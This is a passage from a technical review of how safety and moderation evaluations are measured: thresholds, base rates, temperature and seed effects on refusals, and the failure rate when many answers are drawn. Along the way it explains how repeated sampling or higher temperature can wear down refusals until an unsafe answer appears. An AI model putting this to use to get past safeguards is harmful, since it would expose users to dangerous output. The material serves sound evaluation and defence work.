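The same ranking, submitted with different cutoffs K, placed first among 64 submissions and also in the bottom fifth. The winning entry set K to the maximum allowed for every request instead of estimating it. Oard and colleagues doubted that this would work in general, but the formula for F1 shows why it worked in 2008. Adding one more document, with probability p of being relevant, raises F1 whenever p is more than half the current F1. When F1 is around 0.22, adding documents raises it as long as more than about 11% of them are relevant. The 2008 requests were unusually broad, with an estimated 82,403 relevant documents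 on average, and in typical submissions 11% to 13% of the documents between ranks 75,001 and 100,000 were still relevant.

F1 also doesn't account for how long the documents take to read. The track's volunteers, mostly law students, judged about 21.5 documents an hour. At that speed, 100,000 documents take about 4,650 hours and 1,004 take about 47, so a client with a small budget might sensibly prefer the entry that scored 0.053.

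### Separating the ranking from the stopping point

In *Where to Stop Reading a Ranked List?*, Arampatzis and Kamps, from Amsterdam, worked only on choosing K. They took their ranking from ordinary search software and used only its scores to decide where to stop. They assumed that the scores of relevant documents follow a bell curve and those of irrelevant documents follow an exponential curve, which falls steadily from the lowest score. For each request, they fitted a mixture of the two curves to the observed scores. They then used the fitted curves to estimate how many relevant and irrelevant documents lie above each rank, calculated F1 from those estimates, and stopped at the rank where it was highest.

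The track also reported F1 at rank R, where R is the estimated number of relevant documents. This measures the ranking independently of the team's choice of K. The Amsterdam ranking scored 0.1709, the median of the 23 submissions that used only the text of the request. With the team's official cutoffs, its F1 at K was 0.068, well below that group's median of 0.0974. The team then improved the fitting, mainly by accounting for bounded scores and truncated ranked lists. This doubled F1 at K to 0.136 (0.1374 in the paper's text) without changing the ranking. A follow-up with the same title, by Arampatzis, Kamps and Robertson, repeated the comparison and got 0.074 with the old curves and 0.136 with the new ones.

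A median ranking with a good stopping rule beat the median submission by about 40%. The new rule also achieved roughly 80% of the 0.1709 F1 score available by stopping at rank R, where R is the number of relevant documents, though that score is only a rough upper limit. Nobody knows R in a real case, and stopping there isn't always best. For one request with an estimated 20,083 relevant documents, F1 peaked at rank 44,524.

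However, the curve-fitting accounts for less of the doubling than it seems to. The team also submitted the same ranking with K fixed at 16,904 for every request, the average number of relevant documents in the previous year, and it scored 0.126. All of these scores are estimates from about 500 judged documents per request, so the gap between 0.126 and 0.136 is weak evidence that curve-fitting is better than a sensible constant.

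The best threshold also depends on its purpose. According to *Score Distributions in Information Retrieval*, a threshold that is optimal for one measure of effectiveness need not be optimal for another. In one of its 2009 tasks, the Legal Track dropped rankings and required teams to submit a yes or no for every document in the collection, according to *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* by Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues.

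### A moderation model that ranks better and decides worse

In legal search, the teams moved the cutoff and kept the ranking. A developer can also leave the threshold alone and change something else, so that the scores move past it. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read text and instructions as a language model does but return a label or a probability instead of prose. One of their datasets has 3,689 posts from the social network Bluesky, of which 1,105 are labelled unsafe. Each model judged every post twice, once alone and once alongside the five most similar posts from the dataset with their correct labels. The results for Laya, when asked for a probability, were these:

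| | Post alone | With five labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.658 | 0.723 |
| Accuracy | 62.2% | 50.5% |
| Unsafe posts caught (recall) | 55.2% | 96.3% |
| Flags that are correct (precision) | 40.4% | 37.3% |
| F1 | 46.7% | 53.8% |

The examples helped Laya rank unsafe posts above safe ones, but they also made it flag far more posts as unsafe. Based on the rates in the table, it wrongly flagged about 900 of the 2,584 safe posts without the examples and nearly 1,800 with them. With the same examples, Jev's AUROC rose from 0.902 to 0.940 and its accuracy from 84.4% to 87.4%.

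Whether Laya got worse depends on what happens to flagged posts. The extra 900 mistakes are a serious problem if the system deletes those posts, but catching 96% of unsafe posts may be worth the extra work if a person checks them. Accuracy isn't a good guide either, since a filter that flagged nothing would be right about 70% of these posts and would beat Laya's accuracy in both columns. A higher threshold may well turn the better ranking into better decisions, but the AUROC doesn't guarantee this, because the gain could lie at thresholds the operator wouldn't use. Checking this would require a new test on labelled posts.

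F1 at a fixed threshold can also mislead. On another dataset, HateXplain, the examples raised Laya's F1 from 57.3% to 59.3%, but its AUROC fell from 0.604 to 0.515, barely better than chance. With the examples, Laya labeled 97.4% of posts offensive. About 42% of HateXplain posts are offensive, so flagging every post would give almost exactly the same F1.

### The same filter on real traffic

Moving a filter from a test set to real traffic can change the value of its flags even if the scores and the threshold stay the same. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If a share π of all items is harmful, the share of its flags that are correct is

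$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

If a filter catches 95% of harmful items and flags 1% of harmless ones, 99% of its flags are correct on a test set that is half harmful (0.475 / 0.480). In ordinary traffic for many products, the harmful share is closer to one item in 1,000. At that rate, a million items include 1,000 harmful ones, and the filter catches 950 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless items, so only 950 of its 10,940 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

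The AUROC, TPR and FPR are the same in both settings. Accuracy is 99% on real traffic, but a filter that flags nothing would score 99.9%. For half of its flags to be correct while it still catches 95% of harmful items, the filter would need an FPR just under 0.1%. At that rate, a test set with 1,000 harmless items would produce about one false alarm, far too few to tell whether the filter had achieved that FPR.

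In published results on the Bluesky benchmark, which Mazzoni and Failla reprint, four language models given the full written policy each scored an F1 of 92% on posts from the benchmark's moderated group, but between 41% and 60% on randomly chosen posts. The system already in deployment fell from 91% to 22%. Random posts presumably include far fewer unsafe ones, which would by itself lower precision, but they may also be harder to judge.

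### When to leave the threshold out

A threshold-free score is still the right one when someone else will set the threshold later. A company that sells a filter to a children's game and to a crime-fiction site can't know which threshold either customer will need, but it can report how well the filter ranks items and let each customer choose a threshold using its own traffic. AUROC is convenient for this because it doesn't depend on how common harmful items are, as long as the harmful and harmless items are of the same kind as in the test. It also helps developers find out what went wrong. Laya's higher AUROC on the Bluesky posts suggests trying a new threshold before retraining, and its lower AUROC on HateXplain suggests removing the examples.

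Evaluators who know roughly where a filter will run can report that part of the curve. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tests detectors for malicious instructions hidden in prompts. Because most real traffic is harmless, it reports the share of attacks caught at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, as well as the AUROC. The arithmetic above suggests testing at even lower rates, because if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the 1% setting produces ten or more false alarms for every attack it catches.

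A score that averages over thresholds should at least average over the decisions the product makes. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that save money by reusing a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. The usual threshold-free score measures how well a model ranks labelled pairs of questions. The paper's score measures the precision of the answers the system would serve, averaged as it reuses answers for more and more questions. One model scored 0.816 on the usual measure and 0.290 on the paper's, while another scored 0.712 and 0.390, so choosing by the usual measure would have picked the worse model for the job.

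Once a product has a threshold, evaluators need to count its decisions at that threshold rather than estimate its error rates. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examined 21 classifiers meant to guard AI agents and found that public code had estimated their error rates by drawing straight lines between points on the ROC curve. For one classifier, the reported false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 was 50%. A direct count found 23 false alarms in 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5%.

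## Temperature and random seed in refusal tests

A language model can refuse a prompt and then comply when given the identical prompt again, and the temperature affects how often this happens. Evaluators often set the temperature to 0 to make their results repeatable, while many products run well above that.

### From logits to refusals

At each step, the model computes a score called a *logit* for every token it could write next. The sampling software divides the logits by the temperature T and turns them into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

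$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where z<sub>i</sub> is the logit of token i. Suppose an answer to a harmful prompt can open in only two ways, with "Sorry", which leads to a refusal, or with "Sure", which leads to compliance. If "Sorry" is ahead by 2 logits, the probability of "Sure" is 1/(1 + e<sup>2/T</sup>). That is 12% at temperature 1, 5% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.3. Greedy decoding, which the formula approaches as T falls to 0, never picks "Sure". At temperature 2 the probability is 27%.

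The formula is symmetrical, so if "Sure" leads by 2 logits, greedy decoding complies every time, while sampling at temperature 1 produces a refusal 12% of the time. Raising the temperature moves both kinds of prompt towards an even chance, so its effect on the unsafe-response rate depends on how many prompts favour each answer and by how much. A model with good safety training should favour refusal on most harmful prompts, which is a reason to expect more unsafe answers at higher temperatures. But if "Sorry" leads by 10 logits, the chance of "Sure" at temperature 1 is only about 1 in 22,000.

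Real refusals depend heavily on their first few words. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that 87 of 91 greedy refusals by the small model Qwen2.5-7B began "I'm sorry, but I". But the two-word example overstates the danger, because a model that misses its usual opening can refuse in other words. On prompts the model refused under greedy decoding, 43% of its samples at temperature 2 departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those continued with a different refusal wording.

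Two other settings limit which tokens the software can pick. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The *random seed* is the number that starts the software's sequence of random picks, and changing it gives a new sample under otherwise identical settings.

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) found that open models that looked safe at their default settings were far less safe at other settings.

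### Four small models at 20 settings

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) is the most detailed study of how seeds and temperature affect refusals. It tests four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Larsen took 876 harmful requests from the public benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench and sent each one to every model at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), with five seeds per temperature. The models ran without a system prompt and without top-p or top-k sampling. Claude 3.5 Haiku, acting as judge, labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

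Larsen's *Safety Stability Index* measures how consistently one prompt gets the same label:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\text{answers with the most common label}}{\text{all answers to the prompt}}.$$

One request for copyrighted text drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. The index is 1 when all the labels agree and can't fall much below one third. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is under 0.8. A *flip* is a looser criterion, met when a prompt receives at least two different labels.

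Across all 20 settings, 18% to 28% of prompts flipped, depending on the model, and 7% to 12% were unstable. These figures combine the effects of seed and temperature. The table below shows the share of prompts that flipped when only the seed changed.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
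| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

On average, the flip rate rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1, and about half of the rise comes between 0 and 0.3. For Qwen 3 8B, almost nothing changes after that. A product that runs at a cautious 0.3 is therefore already some way from a greedy test. (The flips at temperature 0 come from the serving hardware and the judge, since greedy decoding makes no random picks.)

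Temperature has a statistically significant but small effect on stability. Larsen reports a p-value below 0.001 and a Kendall's W of 0.038. Kendall's W runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the four temperatures rank in the same order of stability across prompts. With 3,504 pairs of model and prompt, even a faint pattern passes a significance test. The mean single-temperature index fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. One dissenting answer out of five lowers a prompt's index by 0.2, so this drop equals one extra dissenting answer on about one prompt in six.

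More flips did not mean more compliance. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers, so temperature 1 looks safest by compliance rate even though temperature 0 looks safest by flip rate. Larsen suggests that sampling at high temperature may produce muddled text that fails to help with the request, in which case the lower compliance would not come from better refusals.

Much of the instability also comes from copyright requests, which many people would not think of as dangerous. Larsen sorted the prompts into 12 categories by keyword. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Copyright requests also had the highest compliance rate, 46%. Whether a model should print a passage from a novel is a matter of degree, but the judge had to give each answer one of three labels. The headline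 flip rate would probably be much lower if the prompts covered only weapons and self-harm.

The measured flip rate also depends on the judge. For the same Llama 3.1 8B answers, 32% of prompts flipped with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 27% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. On two models that both judges labelled, they agreed on 89% of answers. Because most answers were refusals, judges that used each label as often as these two did would agree on about 71% by chance. Claude labelled 2,915 answers as fully compliant, while Llama labelled 1,955. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for those two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge error may not have caused this drop, because the answers on which judges disagree may also be the ones where the model's responses vary most.

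Many benchmarks use only two labels, safe and unsafe. The average flip rate across the four models was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as unsafe, and 11.4% when it counted as safe. Counting partial help as safe therefore removes more than half of the flips. The rest are changes between full compliance and a safer response, which should worry developers.

### How many answers each prompt needs

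Larsen also measured how often a small sample gives the same label as a larger one. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama judge, as the share of prompts where the most common label in a small sample matched the most common label across all five seeds at the same temperature.

| Temperature | One answer per prompt | Three answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
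| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

To get above 97% agreement, Larsen recommends one answer per prompt with greedy decoding, three at temperature 0.3, and all five at 0.7 or 1. An evaluator who pools several temperatures needs ten answers per prompt.

The recommendations for the higher temperatures are less well supported than they appear. The study used the same five answers as its reference, so their perfect agreement with it doesn't show whether five are enough. The 98.7% figure at temperature 0 means that one greedy answer is a good guide to other greedy answers, but it doesn't measure how well that answer predicts what users get from a product running at temperature 1.

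The most common label isn't a very good target for a safety test. If a model refuses a request three times and complies twice, the most common label is "refusal", which leaves out the two unsafe answers. An evaluator who has collected all five answers can instead report the share that were unsafe.

### A steady average can hide changing labels

A benchmark score can be stable even if a tenth of the labels can change from one run to the next, because most of the changes cancel out. For example, a model might always refuse 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts and comply with each of the other 100 half the time. Each run would produce about 50 unsafe answers, a rate of 5%, and about 95% of runs would score between 4% and 6%. Yet any two runs would disagree on about 50 prompts. A second model that always complies with the same 50 prompts and always refuses the rest would also score 5%, but its labels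 would never change.

The two models give ordinary users unsafe answers equally often, and an evaluator can estimate that rate from one answer per prompt at the deployed temperature if there are many prompts. The difference between the models matters if the evaluator wants to know which requests are a problem, or if users can retry, because repeated attempts will eventually get an unsafe answer to any of the 100 prompts that the first model refuses only some of the time.

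Changes in individual verdicts can also cancel out in tests of real models. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), repeated greedy runs changed between 1.0% and 4.3% of the verdicts but barely moved the averages. The changes don't always cancel out, though. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a safe model's safety score after one run differed from its score over ten runs by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale.

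A more stable model can also be less safe. Gemma 3 12B was the most stable of Larsen's four models, but it refused the smallest share of harmful prompts, 78.5%. Qwen 3 8B refused the most, 92.5%, but flipped on 27.7% of prompts. Larsen advises low temperatures for safety-critical uses. They make behaviour more predictable, but they also make a model more likely to comply with a harmful prompt when "Sure" is the most likely first word of its response.

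A later replication changes how to interpret the early finding by Huang and colleagues. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 answers per prompt at each of 49 settings. The average share of unsafe answers stayed near 20% at every setting except the highest temperatures. Within that average, the chance of an unsafe answer fell for many prompts and rose from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. Unsafe rates climbed steadily with temperature only when the researchers counted a prompt as a failure if any of its answers was unsafe.

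### Does a higher temperature raise the average?

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrowed a method that engineers use to test electronics at high temperatures. The study tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH benchmark. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Anything other than a coherent, safe answer counted as a failure, including hedged non-refusals and gibberish.

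For three of the models, the failure rate hardly changed with temperature. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, but this does not show that the model became safer. At temperature 0, 6.1% of its answers were gibberish and only 1.7% were harmful answers or non-refusals, so most of the drop must have come from fewer gibberish answers. Greedy decoding, which is used at temperature 0, is known to produce repetitive text, and the judge may have classed this as gibberish.

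In a preliminary run on a different set of prompts, the failure rate of Gemma 3N E4B rose with temperature, from 5.5% at 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. On the main set of prompts, the model failed 19.5% of the time at temperature 0. Changing the prompts therefore changed the failure rate by 14 points, compared with about two points for raising the temperature from 0 to 1.

Broadwater mainly concludes that shallow testing hides failures. With three answers per prompt at temperature 0, Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B had similar, nearly perfect benchmark scores of 0.978 and 0.989. With 100 answers per prompt, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. But drawing more answers makes an average more precise without systematically lowering it. If I apply the benchmark's scoring rule, which gives half credit for a non-refusal, to the labels from the 100-answer test, Gemma scores about 0.88.

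The two parts of the study used the same prompts at the same temperature, so the ten-point drop probably reflects a difference in grading.

Other studies did find that models gave unsafe answers more often on average at higher temperatures. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports that attacks on most of its models succeeded more often as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, although the rate for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B rose only from 53.3% to 53.9%. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), two small reasoning models gave more unsafe answers at higher temperatures, with a sharp rise above 0.8 on one benchmark. Top-p and top-k had milder effects.

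Both of these studies used prompts designed to break through a model's refusals, whereas Larsen sent plain requests, which may explain the disagreement. A partly successful attack leaves "Sorry" only slightly more likely than a compliant opening, so the model still refuses under greedy decoding but can comply when sampled at a higher temperature. If so, a temperature sweep on plain requests will understate the effect on users who are trying to get around the safeguards.

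### Keeping the greedy refusal at high temperature

Some products need a high temperature, for example to write varied stories. Howard and colleagues propose *refusal-gated decoding*, which lets a developer sample at high temperature and still keep most of the refusals that greedy decoding would give. It works as follows:

1. The model starts a greedy answer, and the software compares each new token with a list of known refusal openings.
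2. If the text stops matching every opening on the list, the software throws it away and samples a normal high-temperature answer from the original prompt.
3. If the text still matches when the answer ends, the user gets the greedy refusal.

Most non-refusals drop out after a token or two, so the check adds only 2% to 4% to the typical response time for them.

The researchers tested seven open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts, about half of which the models should refuse, using ten seeds at each of three temperatures. They mainly measured the share of greedy refusals that remained refusals after sampling. At temperature 2, this share averaged 91.9% across models and benchmarks with ordinary sampling and 98.3% with the gate. The table shows results for two of the models on the largest set of prompts.

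| Model and method | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary sampling | 94.5% | 92.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, gated | 96.8% | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary sampling | 98.5% | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gated | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.5% |

Most of the loss under ordinary sampling comes above temperature 1.5, well outside the range that Larsen and Broadwater tested. At temperature 1, the gate has much less to fix. The Llama figures also depend on a special rule for discarding unlikely tokens. With the model's default top-p setting, nearly every answer at temperature 2 was garbled.

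This measure can only count lost refusals, not new ones, because it starts from prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also report how often the model correctly refused a harmful prompt or answered a harmless one. With ordinary sampling, that share was 83.8% at temperature 1 and 82.4% at temperature 2, a much smaller drop than the one in the table. Some of the lost refusals were presumably refusals of harmless prompts, so losing them was an improvement. The gate preserves those refusals too, and it does nothing about harmful prompts that the model already answers under greedy decoding.

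The gate is useful to evaluators because, if a product uses it, the model will nearly always refuse users the same prompts it refused in a greedy test. Even without a gate, prompts with harmless greedy answers mostly got harmless answers when sampled. At temperature 2, between 0.7% and 1.4% of the samples for those prompts were harmful.

### Frontier models without a temperature setting

Developers of several frontier models no longer let customers choose the temperature. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 33 models out of 205 with no such control: 27 from OpenAI, five from Anthropic (starting with Claude Opus 4.7) and one from Google. When *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) requested temperature 0 from four models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 returned an error and had to run at the default. *Do Language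 Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) also had to run Claude Opus 5 at the default, because that model rejects temperature, top-p and top-k settings. Google leaves the temperature setting available for Gemini 3 but strongly recommends the default of 1, according to *HalluHard* (2026).

This removes one mismatch between tests and products, because an outside evaluator can't run these models greedily while customers sample from them. But it also removes the easiest way to make a test repeatable. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) points out that no setting available to customers can eliminate variation between runs of current Claude models. Evaluators have to draw several answers per prompt to learn how stable a refusal is. They should also check that the temperature they report was actually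 applied. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an intermediary service accepted a temperature of 0 for OpenAI's reasoning models and silently discarded it.

There is little evidence on how temperature affects refusals in the strongest models. *HalluHard* tested Claude Opus 4.5 at temperatures 0 and 1 and got almost identical scores, 60.0 and 59.6, but it measures how often a model makes things up rather than whether it refuses. In Broadwater's test, the failure rate of GPT-4o, now an old model, stayed flat up to temperature 0.8. Size alone doesn't seem to protect refusals, since the largest model that Howard and colleagues tested, Qwen3.8-27B, had the largest drop in refusals at temperature 2.

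## The number of answers drawn from a model

Sampling makes refusals partly random, so a user's risk depends on both how likely each answer is to be unsafe and how many answers the product draws. A chatbot usually draws one answer per message, but a writing tool may draw four and show them side by side, a coding assistant may draw ten and keep the best, and many chat products have a button that draws again. Most safety tests draw one or a few answers per prompt and report the average.

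### What the product does with the answers

Suppose a product draws n answers to the same prompt, each with probability p of being unsafe. The statistic that describes the user's risk depends on what the product does with those answers.

| What the product does | Statistic that fits | Value for p = 1%, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shows one answer | Average unsafe-response rate | 1% |
| Shows all n answers | Chance that at least one is unsafe | 9.6% |
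| Shows the answer a ranker picks | Unsafe-response rate of the picked answers | Almost 0 to 9.6% |
| Lets the user retry up to n times | Chance that every try is safe | 90.4% |

A user who wants a harmful answer needs only one, so offering a retry button is safe only if every answer is safe. The probability that every answer is safe is 100% minus the probability that at least one is unsafe. Researchers who test abilities use the same pair of statistics. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines *pass@k* as the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds and *pass^k* as the probability that all k succeed. If an unsafe answer counts as a success, pass@k averaged over prompts becomes the *failure rate over n draws*, the share of prompts for which at least one of n answers is unsafe.

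Success on every try also matters for harmless requests. A model that handles a routine question properly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of handling it properly 100 times in a row.

The ranker's row has a range because the failure rate depends on which answer the ranker picks. A ranker that always picks a safe answer when there is one fails only when all ten are unsafe, which almost never happens at p = 1%. But a ranker that rewards helpfulness may pick the one answer that complied with a harmful request over nine refusals, and then the user sees an unsafe answer whenever any of the ten is unsafe. Averaging the grades of all ten answers gives the same result in both cases, so the evaluator has to run the ranker and grade the answer it picks.

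### Why an average cannot be put into the formula

The values for at least one failure follow from a short calculation. One answer is safe with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n are safe with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so

$$\text{chance of at least one unsafe answer} = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each answer independently has probability p of being unsafe, the probability of at least one unsafe answer among n answers is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, this is 1% at n = 1, 9.6% at n = 10 and 63% at n = 100. Changing the temperature changes p but not the formula.

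However, p is defined for a single prompt, while a benchmark reports an average over many prompts. The table shows the failure rate over n draws for three hypothetical models, each with an average unsafe-response rate of 1%.

| How the failures are spread | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| A tenth of prompts fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
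| One prompt in 100 always fails, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For the last model, retrying makes no difference. The first and last rows are the two extremes. For a given average, the failure rate over n draws is highest when failures are spread evenly across prompts and lowest when they all come from prompts that always fail. An average of 1% is therefore consistent with a failure rate over 100 draws anywhere from 1% to 63%.

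Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responds to draft testing guidance from the US standards agency. It recommends that evaluators publish the variance for each task alongside the average, because developers can target failures that recur on the same tasks but not failures that occur on different tasks from run to run.

Real models fall between the extremes. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sent 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts to two small models, drawing five answers per prompt in a first run and 150 in a second.

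| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 draws | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 draws | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 5 draws | 771 (13.5%) | 84 (1.5%) |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 150 draws | 1,554 (27.3%) | 290 (5.1%) |

The average failure rate hardly changed, but the number of prompts that failed at least once doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. If every prompt had failed at the average rate, nearly all of Qwen's prompts and 61% of Gemma's would have failed at least once in 150 draws. The failures were concentrated in far fewer prompts, but five draws were still not enough to find them all.

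*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) concludes that testing with three or fewer answers per prompt underestimates the risk of failure. This is true only for products that show several answers or allow retries.

The gap becomes very large with thousands of draws. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1, using 313 plainly worded harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

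| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A program can retry a request 10,000 times, though no ordinary user does. Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B look about equally safe on one greedy answer but very different after 10,000 samples. Llama 3.1 8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen at first, but on more after 1,000 samples per request.

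Measured ability also depends on the number of answers drawn. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on about 500 business tasks. The trained version was clearly better with one attempt per task. In the banking scenario, for example, the success rate rose from 48% to 62%. With five attempts per task, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it almost disappeared. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do.

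### Estimating the rate from the answers in hand

An evaluator who has drawn N answers to a prompt and found C of them unsafe can estimate the failure rate for any smaller number of draws n. The standard estimator asks what share of all possible sets of n answers, taken from the N, contains at least one unsafe answer:

$$1 - \binom{N-C}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

With 2 unsafe answers out of 20, the estimate for five draws is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 45%. Putting the observed 10% into the earlier formula gives 41%. That shortcut is too low on average because it treats the observed share as the exact probability. The evaluator should do the calculation for each prompt and then average the results. Averaging first would make the model that always fails on one prompt in 100 appear to fail on 63% of prompts.

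More draws also do less for the precision of an average than they seem to. If a test has M randomly chosen prompts and N draws for each, the variance of the average rate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{s}{N}\right),$$

where τ² is the variance of the true rates between prompts and s is the average of p(1 − p), which measures the chance variation in a single answer. Increasing N shrinks only the second term. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, a false precision of almost three to one.

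The two statistics therefore need different designs. An evaluator who can collect 10,000 answers does best to estimate the average rate from one answer to each of 10,000 prompts, provided that many suitable prompts exist. Measuring the failure rate over 100 draws with the same number of answers means using 100 prompts and drawing 100 answers to each.

As a compromise, Broadwater and Broadwater drew five answers per prompt, then trained a simple classifier on the text of the prompts to predict which prompts with no failures so far were most likely to fail later. The tenth of prompts it ranked riskiest contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected from a random tenth. For Qwen, choosing prompts similar to those that had already failed worked almost as well.

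If a test has few prompts, one answer per prompt can be too few even for a reliable average. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran the same four model files twice on 200 prompts, with one greedy answer each. A retrained model's rate of unsafe answers was 3 percentage points higher than the original model's in one run and 5.5 points lower in the other. Judging stored answers again did not reveal this variation, since the text stayed the same. The paper switched to eight new answers per prompt for its main results.

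### Predicting 1,000 draws from 100

The estimator stops working when n exceeds the number of answers drawn. For larger n, an evaluator has to assume something about how p varies between prompts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that p follows a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average of p is α/(α + β). A small α means that many prompts have a p close to 0.

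Given that assumption, the number of unsafe answers among n draws follows a *beta-binomial distribution*, which combines the spread between prompts with the luck of the draw. The failure rate over N draws is then approximately

$$r_N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The share of prompts that have stayed safe therefore shrinks as a power of N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) contains an earlier derivation of this result. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average p is 9%, and the failure rate is about 74% over 100 draws and 89% over 1,000. If every prompt had a p of 9%, it would already be above 99.9% at 100 draws.

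The prediction takes three steps. Feng and colleagues draw n answers to each prompt and count the unsafe ones. They find the α and β that make those counts most likely. They then extend the curve from the failure rate they measured, using

$$r_N \approx 1 - (1 - r_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

A larger α means faster growth. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

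The test of the method covered 159 harmful requests and the twelve combinations of three published attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 draws per request, the method predicted the failure rate over 1,000 draws with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed share of unsafe answers, p, into 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, was off by 12.04 points. It wrongly treats a request with no failures so far as perfectly safe. A request with a 0.5% chance of an unsafe answer on each draw has a 61% chance of showing no failure in 100 draws, yet it will almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000.

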